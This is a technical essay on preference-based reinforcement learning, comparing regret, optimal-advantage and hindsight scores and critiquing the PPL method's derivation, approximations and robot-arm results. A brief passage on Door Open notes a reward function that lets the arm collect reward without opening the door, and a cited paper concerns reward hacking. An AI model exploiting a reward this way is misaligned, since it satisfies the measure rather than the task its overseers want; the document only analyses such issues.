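| good, bad | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −2 |
| bad, good | 1 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 |

The segments have the same return and optimal advantage, but negative regret predicts that annotators prefer "bad, good" 73 per cent of the time. The first action in "good, bad" is correct, yet it scores −1 because its policy makes a mistake on the next step. The mistake itself scores another −1. In a ten-step segment, a single mistake would lower the score by 10 points if it came at the end but by only 1 if it came at the start.

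This asymmetry comes entirely from the policy labels. If one policy generated both segments, its prospects at the second step would be the same after either first action, so the two totals would be equal. For a policy that chooses by coin flip, both would be −1.5. The assumption that each policy repeats its actions therefore substantially affects the result, and Cho and colleagues use it as their pseudo-label.

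The double counting also matters for estimating J(π). In the cup task, the summed optimal advantage averages −0.118 over rollouts of π and −0.47 over rollouts of μ, which are exactly J(π) − 0.9 and J(μ) − 0.9, where 0.9 is the optimal return. The summed negative regret of π averages −0.176, because the arm's poor lifts lower the score of its grips as well as their own. Negative regret may explain the labels better, but its sum over a rollout does not measure how far the policy falls short of the optimum.

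### Can labels depend on a policy nobody sees?

Annotators see a segment, not the policy that generated it, so it seems odd that their labels should depend on Q under that policy. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, answer that viewers can extend the behaviour they are watching into the future. Judging by optimal advantage asks more of them, since they may not know what optimal behaviour looks like. For a segment of L steps from a policy π, Assmus and colleagues use the score

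r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(L−2) r_(L−1) + γ^(L−1) [ Q^π(s_L, a_L) + error ]

The error term allows for viewers misjudging the future by up to a fixed amount. This score includes the future only once, at the end of the clip, and gives both segments in the two-step example a 1. Labels can therefore depend on the generating policy without the score counting late mistakes twice.

How well annotators can predict what happens after a clip depends on how much it reveals about the policy. Suppose an annotator knows both μ and π and initially thinks each equally likely to have produced a clip. After one fast lift, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of μ. But if the clip stops after a handle grip, the odds are only 8 to 5 in favour of π. Averaging over the two policies gives the handle a 0.64 chance of success and the rim 0.54, so the annotator prefers the handle. If both clips came from μ, the true chances are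 0.34 for the handle and 0.52 for the rim. Scoring the clips by their correct policy would therefore favour the rim and fail to explain the annotator's choice.

Annotators may also have in mind the policy they expect the agent to follow after training. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that people judge each action by its advantage under that policy. In a human study, priming participants' beliefs about the agent's capabilities significantly changed their preferences. This is good evidence that labels depend on an expected continuation, but it doesn't show that people expect the continuation to come from the policy that generated the segments.

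Dandekar and colleagues also ask how well annotators should expect the agent to act. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Annotators who assume perfect driving prefer the short road, and a car trained on their labels may go over the edge if it drives less than perfectly. The best labels come from annotators whose beliefs match what the agent can achieve after training. In simulations, beliefs close to this ideal usually produced the best policies, and assuming optimal behaviour often produced worse ones. On this view, labels for segments from μ should not reflect μ's clumsy lifting if training will correct it.

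Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a score that doesn't require knowing which continuation the annotator imagines. This score, the bootstrapped return, is the summed reward plus V(last state), where V is the annotator's own estimate of what will follow, and the learner fits r and V together. In one of their examples, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid, and the annotator wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right. This annotator prefers a clip in which the robot moves left, away from the treasure. A learner that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and fits the optimal advantage, will infer that there is a large reward on the left. If the learner fits the bootstrapped return instead, the mistaken belief affects V but not r.

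They prove that the fitted reward ranks long-run behaviour correctly if annotators compare clips by the futures they imagine, even when those futures are wrong. The method also works if annotators only add up rewards, since V can then be zero everywhere. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice. Separating the reward from V is attractive for estimating J(π) because a reward that included the expectations annotators formed while watching μ would carry them over to π.

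### What people's labels show

The most detailed evidence comes from a delivery game that Knox and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants first learned the rules, with rewards expressed in dollars: 50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and small costs for most moves. They then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers had set the rewards, so they could calculate each route's score instead of guessing what people valued. After they removed participants who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 labels from 50 people remained.

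The optimal advantage predicted these labels better than summed reward did. The average loss was 0.57 for the optimal advantage, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin flip, equivalent to giving the actual answers probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent. Where the difference in summed reward was the same, people still tended to favour the route that improved the vehicle's prospects more. With small sets of labels, fitting the optimal advantage also led to near-optimal policies more often than fitting summed reward did, while with large sets both led to near-optimal policies. But both scores leave much of people's behaviour unexplained, and the game contained no chance, so it couldn't separate good decisions from good luck.

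Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used similar games and found that the interface changes which score fits the labels. When the screen displayed each route's summed reward or its shortfall from optimal behaviour, people's labels moved significantly towards the displayed quantity, with about 40 participants in each group. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also moved their labels towards it, with 10 in each group. When participants moved on to a different game, only the training on summed reward still had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that calculating the optimal advantage had tired people out. Even so, people without training followed the optimal advantage more closely than the group trained on summed reward followed summed reward.

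Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved labels slightly but significantly towards summed reward, with nine people per group. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. A further experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that outcomes depended on luck as well as decisions. Asking which path people would prefer "to start with" was meant to make them consider where the vehicle ended up, including by luck, but it moved their labels significantly towards the optimal advantage. This is thin evidence, with ten people per group, but it is a good reason to store the exact question with the labels.

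Neither study's main comparison includes Q under the generating policy, so they support looking beyond summed reward but don't specifically support PPL's score. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how people form their preferences. The labels in their offline experiments came from a program that estimated regret, so good results there can't show that people judge by regret. Programs often replace annotators in this field, and the choice of score then determines the labels. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) labels whole trajectories by regret and avoids labelling short segments by summed reward, because such labels don't match human judgements. Labelling whole trajectories makes it harder to tell which step deserves the credit.

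### Scores that use hindsight

Optimal advantage and negative regret both require annotators to look past luck. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead lets annotators judge an action by how it turned out, and corrects for luck later. In its example, a gamble leads to a good state one time in ten and to a bad state otherwise, while a safe action always gives a reward of 0. In the dataset's four comparisons, the gamble beats the safe action twice and loses to it once, and a lucky gamble beats an unlucky one. Three of the five gambles therefore turn out well, compared with one in ten in reality. Summed reward credits part of each win to the decision to gamble, so gambling looks better than playing safe.

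Gao and colleagues make the reward of each action depend on what follows within the segment, and score the segment by the sum:

Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ | the next k steps)

To get an ordinary reward for an action, they then average its value over the futures that tend to follow it, which they learn from a large set of unlabelled trajectories. If the gamble is worth +1 before a good state and −1 before a bad one, its average is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the safe action has the higher reward.

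The generating policy still matters, because the unlabelled trajectories also come from some policy and the average depends on how that policy continues. A grip by the handle would look worse if the trajectories came from μ than if they came from π. But developers no longer need a policy label for each compared segment, and they can choose unlabelled data from a policy close to the one they want to evaluate.

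### When annotators follow a different score

Developers can't be sure which score their annotators follow, so it matters how much damage a wrong choice does. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the common case where labels follow the optimal advantage but the learner fits summed reward. The learned function then estimates the optimal advantage, and training treats it as a reward.

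If the advantage estimate is exact, using it as the reward does no harm. Without an entropy bonus, the best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so the highest possible total from any state is also zero, and only optimal actions achieve it. Using the advantage also makes training easier, because an action's immediate reward already accounts for its later consequences. This may explain why fitting summed reward has worked so well in practice, even though summed reward describes people's choices poorly.

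Estimated scores are not exact. When segments have equal length, the labels don't determine a constant added to every step's score, so the best action's estimated score may be slightly above or below zero. If some loop through the environment has a positive total score, an agent that maximises its total score will repeat the loop forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish even where it should continue.

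Knox and colleagues compared this use of the estimate with taking the action that has the highest estimated advantage. The results differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid tasks. In 73 of those, they had correctly predicted the better method from the best loop's total and whether optimal behaviour ends the task. Extending the compared segments with zero-reward steps after the task ends moves the estimates closer to zero but doesn't completely remove the bias.

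The standard set-up for chat models ends the episode with each response. Ignoring the later turns is hard to justify if the fitted function is a reward. The same analysis suggests reading the function as an optimal advantage instead. Under that reading, the score already includes the best continuation of the conversation, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct. This holds only if annotators judged each response by how well the conversation could go afterwards, and not by how it would go with the model that wrote the response.

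## Using a segment as a rollout of the policy that produced it

Negative regret contains the term D, which averages over everything the generating policy might have done after each action, but a dataset records only what the policy did once. In PPL, Cho and colleagues first use a theorem to express D through action probabilities, so the learner needs neither a reward nor a value function. They then treat the labelled segment as the one available rollout of its generating policy. The theorem is exact, but treating the segment this way is an approximation that introduces errors and limits what the policy labels can contribute.

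In the formulas, μ is the policy that generated the segment, π is the policy being trained, and π\* is the optimal policy when the objective includes an entropy bonus of weight α. The cup figures and the calculations of weights, shifts and biases are not from the paper.

### The policy deviation theorem

Cho and colleagues prove that, for any policy μ,

Q\*(s, a) − Q^μ(s, a) = α D(μ, π\*; s, a)

D(μ, π\*; s, a) = E[ Σ γˡ KL(μ‖π\*)(s_l) ], summed over l = 1, 2, …

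The expectation is over rollouts of μ that begin with action a in state s. KL(μ‖π\*)(s_l) is the KL divergence of μ from π\* in the state that μ reaches l steps later. The sum starts at l = 1 because both Q-functions take the first action as given.

The proof needs only one equation, applied repeatedly. Both Q-functions collect the same reward for a, so they can differ only in the value of the next state s′:

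Q\*(s, a) − Q^μ(s, a) = γ E[ V\*(s′) − V^μ(s′) ]

Acting once as μ does in s′, and optimally afterwards, lowers the value by α KL(μ‖π\*)(s′). If the arm also continues as μ after that, the value falls by a further Q\*(s′, a′) − Q^μ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that μ took in s′. This difference is the original gap one step later, so each substitution of the equation into itself adds a KL term with one more factor of γ than the last.

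Cho and colleagues prove more abstractly that Q^μ = Q\* − αD. They construct an operator whose only fixed point is Q^μ, then show that Q\* − αD is also a fixed point. Their proof requires γ < 1 because each application of the operator must shrink errors by a factor of γ. Their experiments use γ = 1, a case that repeated substitution still covers because every episode ends after a fixed number of steps.

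The cup task, with α = 0.5 and no discounting, provides a check. Once the arm holds the cup by the handle, optimal lifting is worth 1.010. Lifting as μ does is worth 0.590, the sum of a 0.34 chance of success and an entropy bonus of 0.25. The gap is 0.420, which is α times the KL divergence of 0.84 given earlier. When the arm holds the cup by the rim, the gap is 0.899 − 0.770 = 0.129, which is α times the divergence of 0.258.

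No reward appears on the right-hand side of the theorem. This matters because many reward functions share the same optimal policy. Suppose the reward function added 0.3 for gripping the handle and subtracted 0.3 at the lift. The summed reward of a clip that stops after the grip would rise by 0.3, but its regret would stay the same, because the later loss cancels the early gain in both Q^μ and V\*.

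Kim and colleagues prove the same theorem for the KL-penalised objective of language-model training. Under the penalty, Q\* equals V\* + α log(π\*/π_ref), and following μ for one step incurs an average penalty of α log(μ/π_ref). The two reference terms cancel in D, leaving α KL(μ‖π\*) as before. Only the score of the current action changes, from α log π\* to α log(π\*/π_ref).

### From the theorem to a loss

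The theorem gives the negative regret of one step in the form already introduced, with μ as the generating policy:

α [ log π\*(a|s) − D(μ, π\*; s, a) ]

The first term is high for actions that the optimal policy often takes. The second term lowers the score according to how badly μ acts afterwards. For μ's two grips, the handle scores −0.294 − 0.420 = −0.714 and the rim −0.405 − 0.129 = −0.534. The handle's log-probability is 0.11 higher than the rim's, but its full score is 0.18 lower, which is exactly the difference between μ's success rates from the two grips, 0.52 and 0.34.

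Nobody knows π\*, so the method puts π in its place and adjusts π until the scores explain the labels. With a plus sign for the preferred segment and a minus sign for the other, the margin is

m = α Σₜ [ log π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) − log π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻) − D(μ⁺, π; sₜ⁺, aₜ⁺) + D(μ⁻, π; sₜ⁻, aₜ⁻) ]

and the loss is −log σ(m), as for every Bradley–Terry score. Cho and colleagues call the two D terms contrastive KL regularisation. They pull π towards the policy that generated the preferred segment and push it away from the policy that generated the other one. If one policy generated both segments and they start from the same state and action, the terms cancel.

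The regulariser pulls π towards whichever policy won the comparison, so luck can reverse the direction of the pull. Suppose annotators compare one rollout of μ, which succeeds 43 per cent of the time, with one from a later policy that succeeds 78 per cent of the time. When exactly one rollout succeeds, it is the one from μ in about 17 per cent of cases, and the regulariser then pulls π towards the worse policy. The other 83 per cent outweigh these cases only if the dataset has enough comparisons between the two policies.

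Cho and colleagues also consider training on only the preferred segments. Maximising negative regret plus an entropy bonus then amounts to minimising D(μ⁺, π), so the learner copies the policies that generated those segments. Cho and colleagues conclude that further improvement requires new rollouts and new labels, because the preferences in a fixed dataset can improve the policy only so much.

### Replacing many rollouts with one segment

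Calculating D exactly would mean running μ⁺ and μ⁻ many times from every step of every segment. The practical version replaces each D with

(1/L) Σ log( μ(aₜ₊ₗ|sₜ₊ₗ) / π(aₜ₊ₗ|sₜ₊ₗ) ), summed over l = 1, …, L

This takes four shortcuts. The sum stops after L steps, has no discount, and is divided by L to keep the look-ahead on a similar scale to the log-probability of the current action. It also uses the later states and actions from the labelled segment, so the learner runs no new rollouts.

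With γ = 0.99, the weights in the theorem's sum add up to 99, but the division by L in the practical version makes them add up to 1. The generating policy's later behavior therefore counts far less than it should under negative regret. The division also has a benefit. With L = 10, a single mistake at the end of a ten-step segment lowers the score by only 1.9 points instead of 10.

The margin subtracts D for the preferred segment, so log π of its later actions must enter with a plus sign. Cho and colleagues' conference slides reverse both signs in the approximation of the two regularising terms. With L = 10, that version would cancel the training signal from the eleventh action onwards, because the look-ahead terms would exactly offset each action's own term. The slides' formula for unknown policies has the right signs, so this looks like a misprint.

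Kim and colleagues use the same approximation for language models, but they look ahead to the end of the response and divide by the number of steps left. This look-ahead is less arbitrary than a fixed L because a complete response isn't cut off partway.

### Sampled ratios and exact divergences

The formula above uses only the action that the segment shows at each later step. In an appendix, Cho and colleagues give a different version, which calculates the full KL divergence between μ and π at each visited state:

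(1/L) Σ KL(μ‖π)(sₜ₊ₗ), summed over l = 1, …, L

The exact divergence and the sampled ratio agree on average if the actions are fresh draws from μ, but on a single segment they can push π in opposite directions. Suppose π lifts fast from the handle 90 per cent of the time, μ does so 80 per cent of the time, and the preferred segment shows a fast lift. The exact divergence pulls π down towards 80 per cent. The sampled ratio pushes π up towards 100 per cent, because the segment's only lift is fast. Over many fresh rollouts of μ, slow lifts would correct this.

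| Look-ahead | What the record must contain | Effect of the record on one pair's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled log-ratio | Probability of each chosen action | Size only |
| Exact KL at visited states | Probabilities of all actions in each state | Size and direction |
| Deterministic pseudo-label | Nothing | None |

The sampled version only requires developers to store the probabilities of the chosen actions, but the exact version requires more. For a robot whose policy adds normally distributed noise to an intended action, the exact version needs the mean and spread of the distribution at each step. For a language model, it needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, or a saved copy of the model that can recompute those probabilities.

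Even the exact version relies on a single rollout. It averages over the actions μ might have taken in each visited state, but those states all come from one segment.

### What the recorded probabilities can change

In the sampled version, the logarithm of each ratio splits into log μ(a|s) and −log π(a|s). The first part comes from the record and doesn't change as π learns. Adding up the recorded parts gives a constant c for each pair:

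m = c + (terms that contain only π)

The gradient of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m) times the gradient of m. The constant in m has no gradient, so it cannot change which actions a pair makes more or less likely. It only changes the factor σ(−m), and therefore the size of that pair's gradient.

For example, suppose a recording error makes every stored log-probability for the preferred segment too low by 0.1, so each probability is about 10 per cent too small. With 64 steps and L = 10, each of the first 54 steps contributes ten terms, one for each of the next ten actions, and the last ten steps contribute nine, eight and so on down to none, for a total of 585 terms. Dividing by L gives 58.5, and multiplying by the error of 0.1 and by α = 0.1 gives a shift of 0.585.

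If the correct margin is 0, the gradient factor should be 0.50. After the shift it is 0.36, so the pair has about 28 per cent less influence than it should. Some pairs lose influence and others gain it, so the combined gradient across the dataset can change direction.

The error also changes the policy that training converges to. If annotators prefer one segment to the other 73 per cent of the time, the fit raises the margin m to 1. Because the margin already includes a spurious 0.585, the terms that contain π need to contribute only 0.415, which alone would correspond to a preference of 60 per cent. The policy therefore learns too little from these labels, even with unlimited data.

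Similar errors in the two segments' scores usually cancel, but not in Cho and colleagues' offline experiments, which multiply the less preferred segment's whole score by 0.5 to keep the policy close to the data. An error of 0.1 per step in both segments then leaves half of the 0.585 shift, about 0.29. In the main text, the margin is multiplied by α, but the appendix gives the scores without it. Taken literally, the appendix version would increase the full shift from 0.585 to 5.85 and reduce the example pair's gradient factor from 0.50 to 0.003.

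Long responses make the problem worse in Kim and colleagues' objective because it adds one look-ahead average for nearly every token. In the objective as printed, with a weight of 1 and a response of 500 tokens, an error of 0.1 per token in one response shifts the margin by about 50. Kim and colleagues generated their general preference data at a temperature of 0.7, with top-p and top-k sampling and a repetition penalty, and stored token probabilities under the generating models. If they computed those probabilities before applying the decoding settings, such errors are likely. The errors would partly cancel between the two responses, but would cancel less when the responses differ in length.

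Correct records contribute less than one might expect, because the average of −log μ(a|s) is the entropy of μ, which measures how random the policy is, not how good it is. For example, a policy that lifts slowly four times out of five is as random as μ, which lifts fast four times out of five, so the recorded values for their lifts have the same average. Yet from the handle, one succeeds 76 per cent of the time and the other 34 per cent. In the sampled version, information about this difference comes only from the actions in the segments, which are available without policy labels. The recorded values do cancel some of the chance variation in log π(a|s) from one sampled action to the next.

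It therefore matters which version produced a result. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, real policy labels helped more than assumed ones when the data came from a mixture of policies. This finding would be easier to explain if the experiments used the exact version, because its policy labels can change the direction of the gradient. The paper prints both versions but does not state which one the experiments used.

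### Pseudo-labels turn the method back into CPL

When the generating policy is unknown, Cho and colleagues assume that it was deterministic and would always have taken the actions in the segment. Every recorded probability is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so c disappears. (For continuous actions, the density at a single point is infinite. The method drops this infinite term from both sides, which is convenient but has no justification as a calculation of KL divergence.)

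What remains is a sum of log π over the segment's actions, in which most actions appear several times. Number the steps from 0. The action at step j appears once in its own right and once in the look-ahead of each of the previous L steps, or of all previous steps if there are fewer than L. Each look-ahead appearance has weight 1/L, so the total weight is

wⱼ = 1 + min(j, L)/L

and the margin becomes

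m = α Σⱼ wⱼ [ log π(aⱼ⁺|sⱼ⁺) − log π(aⱼ⁻|sⱼ⁻) ]

This is CPL's margin with extra weight on later actions. With L = 10, the weight is 1 for the first action, 1.5 for the sixth, and 2 from the eleventh onwards, so 54 of the actions in a 64-step segment have weight 2. The method is therefore close to CPL with α doubled, except that it gives less weight to the first ten actions.

This formula no longer contains any information about the policy that generated the segment, so if the pseudo-label method outperforms CPL, the cause must be the weights or chance in training. Cho and colleagues set α to 0.1 for both methods, so a fairer test would also run CPL with α = 0.2, and perhaps with the same ramp over the first ten steps. This would take little effort, because it only changes the numbers that multiply the log-probabilities.

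In the sampled version, the weights wⱼ also determine the gradient of m when the policy labels are real. Cho and colleagues compared L = 5, 10 and 20 in online training with 32-step segments. If those runs used sampled ratios, changing L from 5 to 20 altered the constant c and the relative weights of only the first 20 actions, so the comparison provides little evidence about how far ahead the annotator, here a program, was looking.

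Other ways of normalising can weight actions much less evenly. The formula doesn't specify what to do near the end of a segment, where fewer than L actions follow. Dividing by the number that follow, instead of by L, would give the last action a weight of 3.9. Kim and colleagues use this normalisation along the whole response. Under their deterministic pseudo-labels, the first token of a 1,000-token response has weight 1, a token in the middle about 1.7, and the last token about 8.5. In a mathematical solution, the last tokens usually contain the answer, so some of the method's behaviour may come from its emphasis on endings rather than its account of regret.

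### When CPL and DPO are special cases

Setting L to 0 removes the look-ahead and gives exactly CPL, but the method does not approach CPL gradually as L gets smaller. Because of the division by L, a shorter look-ahead does not reduce the total influence of later actions. Even at L = 1, every action after the first has a weight of 2.

Cho and colleagues' formulas do not support their claim that DPO also follows if the reference policy generated both segments. In DPO's usual setting, a response is a single action with nothing after it, so the look-ahead is empty whichever policy generated the response. The score is then α log π(y|x), with no reference-policy term. This is CPL's score, which ranks responses A and B in the earlier example in the opposite order to DPO.

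Treating each token as an action does not rescue the claim. In the sampled version, a token at least L steps into the response then contributes

α [ 2 log π(token) − log π_ref(token) ]

which is the sum of its CPL score and its DPO score. DPO alone would contribute α [ log π(token) − log π_ref(token) ]. Using the exact divergence leads further away from DPO, because the look-ahead then depends on every token that the reference model might have chosen.

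In DPO, the reference policy comes from the KL penalty in the objective, not from a policy label. Hejna and colleagues also derive a multi-step version that sums α log(π/π_ref) along each segment and does not assume that the reference policy generated the data.

Kim and colleagues also start from the KL penalty, so their score for the current action is the same as DPO's. They argue that DPO in effect treats the data as on-policy, as if the policy in training had generated the segments. This works for the exact divergence when μ equals π, because D is then at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. At the start of training, π, π_ref and μ may all be the same model, in which case the exact method takes the same first step as DPO. The agreement ends once π changes, because the stored responses still come from μ.

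For sampled ratios, even the first step can differ. If μ equals π, every log-ratio is zero, but increasing log π for a particular token still increases the margin. The gradients of log π average to zero over fresh samples from π, but not over responses that annotators have sorted into better and worse.

### The continuation helped to decide the label

Using a labelled segment as a rollout causes three errors, and the first comes from how annotators sort the segments. The theorem averages over what μ would do after an action, however it turns out. But the continuation in a preferred segment was selected partly because it turned out well. More labels would not correct this, because annotators would sort the new segments in the same way.

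Suppose μ generated both segments in a pair, the arm gripped the handle in both, and annotators preferred the segment that succeeded. Suppose also that π has reached the optimal policy, again with α = 0.5. The correct D after the grip is 0.84 for both segments, so the look-ahead for the grips should contribute nothing to the margin.

Slow lifts make up 53 per cent of μ's successes from the handle, 3 per cent of its failures and 20 per cent of all its lifts. The log-ratio of μ to π is −1.39 for a slow lift and 1.40 for a fast one. The average estimate of D is therefore −0.08 for the preferred segments and 1.31 for the others. A KL divergence can't be negative, so the first estimate must be wrong. Although μ generated both the successes and the failures, the grips' look-ahead adds about 0.70 to the margin, as if a nearly optimal policy had generated the successes and a much worse one the failures.

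This error may help when training π because it makes slow lifts, which are better, more likely. But CPL already does this through the lift's own log-probability, and the larger margin does not represent what μ would do after the grip. A regret estimate based on these numbers would count the policy's good luck as expected performance.

The same selection occurs in Kim and colleagues' mathematical data. They sampled eight solutions to each problem from one model, kept problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. A program determined every label by checking the final answer. The rest of each solution therefore shows how the model continues when its final answer will be correct, or when it will be incorrect, but not how it continues in general.

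Calculating the exact divergence at the visited states would remove the error in the cup example, because both segments pass through the same state after the grip. In longer tasks, this would remove only part of the error, since success also affects which states appear in the preferred segments. A complete remedy is to return to the state after the action and let μ continue again, without showing the result to the annotator. This is straightforward for a language model, which can resume from any piece of text. A real robot would have to be in the same situation again, and even in simulation, a fresh rollout from every step takes a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues reuse the labelled response for this reason.

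Generating fresh continuations from a few randomly chosen steps would be a compromise that needs less sampling. Comparing them with the reused continuations would also show how large the error is in a particular dataset. If the reused continuations give a lower D than the fresh ones for preferred segments and a higher D for the rest, selection is the likely cause.

### The clip ends too early

The second error comes from the part of the rollout that the segment doesn't contain. With 64 steps and L = 10, a complete look-ahead for every step would need 640 terms, but only 585 are available. Leaving out the other 55, about 9 per cent, amounts to assuming that μ and π behave identically after the segment ends.

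The shortage is small on average but complete at the last step, which no action follows. This is the case that made policy labels seem necessary. If a clip ends when the arm grips the cup, the practical score contains only log π(grip). With the optimal policy in place of π, that score is 0.11 higher for the handle than for the rim, whereas the correct negative regret under μ is 0.18 higher for the rim. The record identifies μ as the policy that generated the clip, but the formula can't use that information without a later action.

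A longer horizon does not help if the segment is short. Cho and colleagues cut 64-step segments from 250-step episodes, so even L = 63 would miss most of what follows an early segment. A short horizon can also miss a difference that appears late. If two policies reach for an object in the same way and differ only in how they put it down 100 steps later, the score of the reaching movements with L = 10 would not reflect that difference.

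When the clip comes from a longer rollout, the simplest remedy is to store the steps after it. It is better if the annotator doesn't see these steps, because then they cannot influence the label directly. The continuation from the clip's last step is then a fresh draw from μ, which also solves the selection problem at that step. For earlier steps, the look-ahead still includes some behaviour that the annotator saw. Cho and colleagues avoid using steps outside the segment because they take up memory, but storing just L extra steps would complete the look-ahead for every step of the clip, unless the episode ends first.

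If the rollout itself stopped at the end of the clip, developers have to run μ again from the final state. Recorded probabilities aren't enough for this, because they cover only the states the arm has already visited. Developers also need μ's checkpoint, its controller or decoding settings, and a way to restore the final state.

This problem affects unfinished reasoning and single turns of a conversation, but not complete language-model responses. In those cases, Kim and colleagues' look-ahead covers the rest of the stored response, but not what the user might write next.

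### Noise inside the logistic loss

Even a fresh and complete continuation is only one of many the policy could have produced. Its log-ratios may be correct on average but vary widely from one rollout to the next. Because the logistic loss is curved, these errors don't cancel over many pairs as they would with a linear loss.

For a margin with mean m and variance v, a second-order approximation gives

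average loss ≈ −log σ(m) + ½ v σ(m) σ(−m)

With m = 1 and v = 1, the first term is 0.31 and the second is 0.5 × 0.731 × 0.269, or about 0.10, so the loss is about 0.41, nearly a third too high. For normally distributed noise, the exact excess is slightly smaller, at 0.09. The error is largest when the two segments have similar scores, and falls to about 0.01 at m = 4.

A variance of 1 is plausible for the robot experiments. Suppose the log-ratio at each step varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. With 64 steps, L = 10 and α = 0.1, the look-ahead on both sides adds about 1.1 to the variance of the margin if the two segments have equal weight in the loss. Reusing each action doesn't average this noise away, because the same log-ratio enters up to ten look-aheads.

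The excess changes the fit because it depends on the margin; a constant excess would not affect training. Suppose annotators prefer a segment 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1. With normal noise of variance 1, unrelated to the labels, an average margin of 1 gives a predicted preference rate of only about 70 per cent. To match the labels, training has to raise the average margin to about 1.2. The noise also depends on π. The log-ratios vary less as π approaches μ and are zero when the two are equal, so the loss favours keeping π near the generating policies, regardless of what annotators want.

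Averaging several independent continuations per step would reduce the variance and the excess loss roughly in proportion to their number. With four, the variance falls from 1 to 0.25 and the excess loss from about 0.10 to 0.025. The averaging has to happen before the logistic function, because averaging the separate losses of each continuation would leave the bias unchanged. Using the exact divergence also helps, because it removes the noise from the choice of actions and leaves only the noise from the choice of states. With at least two fresh continuations, developers can also estimate v and subtract ½ v σ(m) σ(−m) from the loss, although this correction is only approximate when the variance is large.

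## What the experiments with recorded policies show

The main tests of PPL used simulated robot arms, and PPL usually beat methods that ignore which policy generated each segment. But a program labelled the segments in those tests without taking the generating policy into account, so a better model of the annotator can't explain PPL's lead.

### Results on six robot tasks

MetaWorld is a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking an object out of a bin. For six of these tasks, Cho and colleagues recorded rollouts of a half-trained policy that succeeded about 50 per cent of the time. They also built mixed datasets from this policy and one that succeeded 20 per cent of the time. In the dense datasets, a program compared every 64-step segment with every other, while in the sparse datasets each segment appeared in only one comparison.

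The experiments compared PPL with CPL and two other methods. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the preferred segments and ignores the rest. P-IQL fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains a policy on that reward with a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for fixed datasets. The table gives success rates in per cent for CPL / P-IQL / PPL. The averages are not from the paper.

| Task | One policy, dense | One policy, sparse | Two policies, dense | Two policies, sparse |
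|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 22.7 / 62.0 / 83.5 | 26.5 / 72.4 / 87.2 | 1.2 / 51.2 / 59.7 | 18.0 / 48.0 / 83.8 |
| Button Press | 64.3 / 72.3 / 79.8 | 63.7 / 74.5 / 87.3 | 49.7 / 62.5 / 73.8 | 50.8 / 71.0 / 83.5 |
| Door Open | 29.0 / 47.7 / 39.3 | 28.5 / 58.5 / 49.3 | 17.3 / 32.0 / 25.8 | 18.5 / 44.1 / 34.3 |
| Drawer Open | 54.0 / 58.0 / 69.2 | 50.1 / 51.4 / 68.5 | 26.0 / 41.8 / 58.5 | 32.1 / 47.5 / 60.8 |
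| Plate Slide | 65.5 / 70.5 / 64.7 | 65.1 / 76.3 / 64.0 | 59.2 / 67.0 / 69.8 | 67.3 / 72.0 / 71.2 |
| Sweep Into | 69.8 / 65.8 / 72.8 | 72.9 / 79.0 / 73.9 | 51.2 / 59.3 / 57.3 | 55.5 / 64.3 / 63.3 |
| Average | 50.9 / 62.7 / 68.2 | 51.1 / 68.7 / 71.7 | 34.1 / 52.3 / 57.5 | 40.4 / 57.8 / 66.2 |

PPL has the highest score in 14 of the 24 cells, P-IQL in nine, and supervised fine-tuning in one (48.0 for Door Open with one policy and dense comparisons). PPL scores higher than CPL in 22 cells, so the claim by Cho and colleagues that PPL "consistently outperforms other methods" is nearly true for CPL, but it is not true for P-IQL. However, PPL needs only about 6 per cent as many parameters as P-IQL, which is an advantage even where their scores are close.

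Much of PPL's average lead over P-IQL comes from one task, Bin Picking. The lead is 5.5 points with that task included and 2.6 without it. On the mixed dense data for Bin Picking, PPL scored 59.7 with a spread of ±18.6 across four training runs, so its lead over P-IQL there is uncertain, though its lead over CPL, which scored 1.2, is clear. All the scores come from the point in training where the average of the four runs peaked, which assumes developers would know when to stop.

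PPL earned the highest return on Door Open but never had the highest success rate. Cho and colleagues suspect that the task's reward function is badly designed and lets the arm collect reward without opening the door. The ranking of the methods on this task therefore depends on whether J(π) measures reward or success at opening the door.

CPL scores below supervised fine-tuning in 21 of the 24 cells, which is surprising because supervised fine-tuning discards every rejected segment and imitates the rest. Some of PPL's lead over CPL may therefore come from a problem with how CPL was run here, rather than from a benefit of policy labels.

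If policy labels help with mixtures, PPL's score should fall less than the baselines' when the weaker policy's segments are added. With sparse comparisons, PPL loses 5.5 points on average and P-IQL loses 10.9, but with dense comparisons they lose about the same, 10.7 and 10.4. Cho and colleagues say that PPL, unlike the baselines, does better with sparse data than with dense data, and they infer that it benefits from more varied states and actions. But P-IQL's average is also about six points higher with sparse data, with or without the weaker policy's segments, so the improvement isn't unique to PPL.

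### A near-tie on CPL's original data

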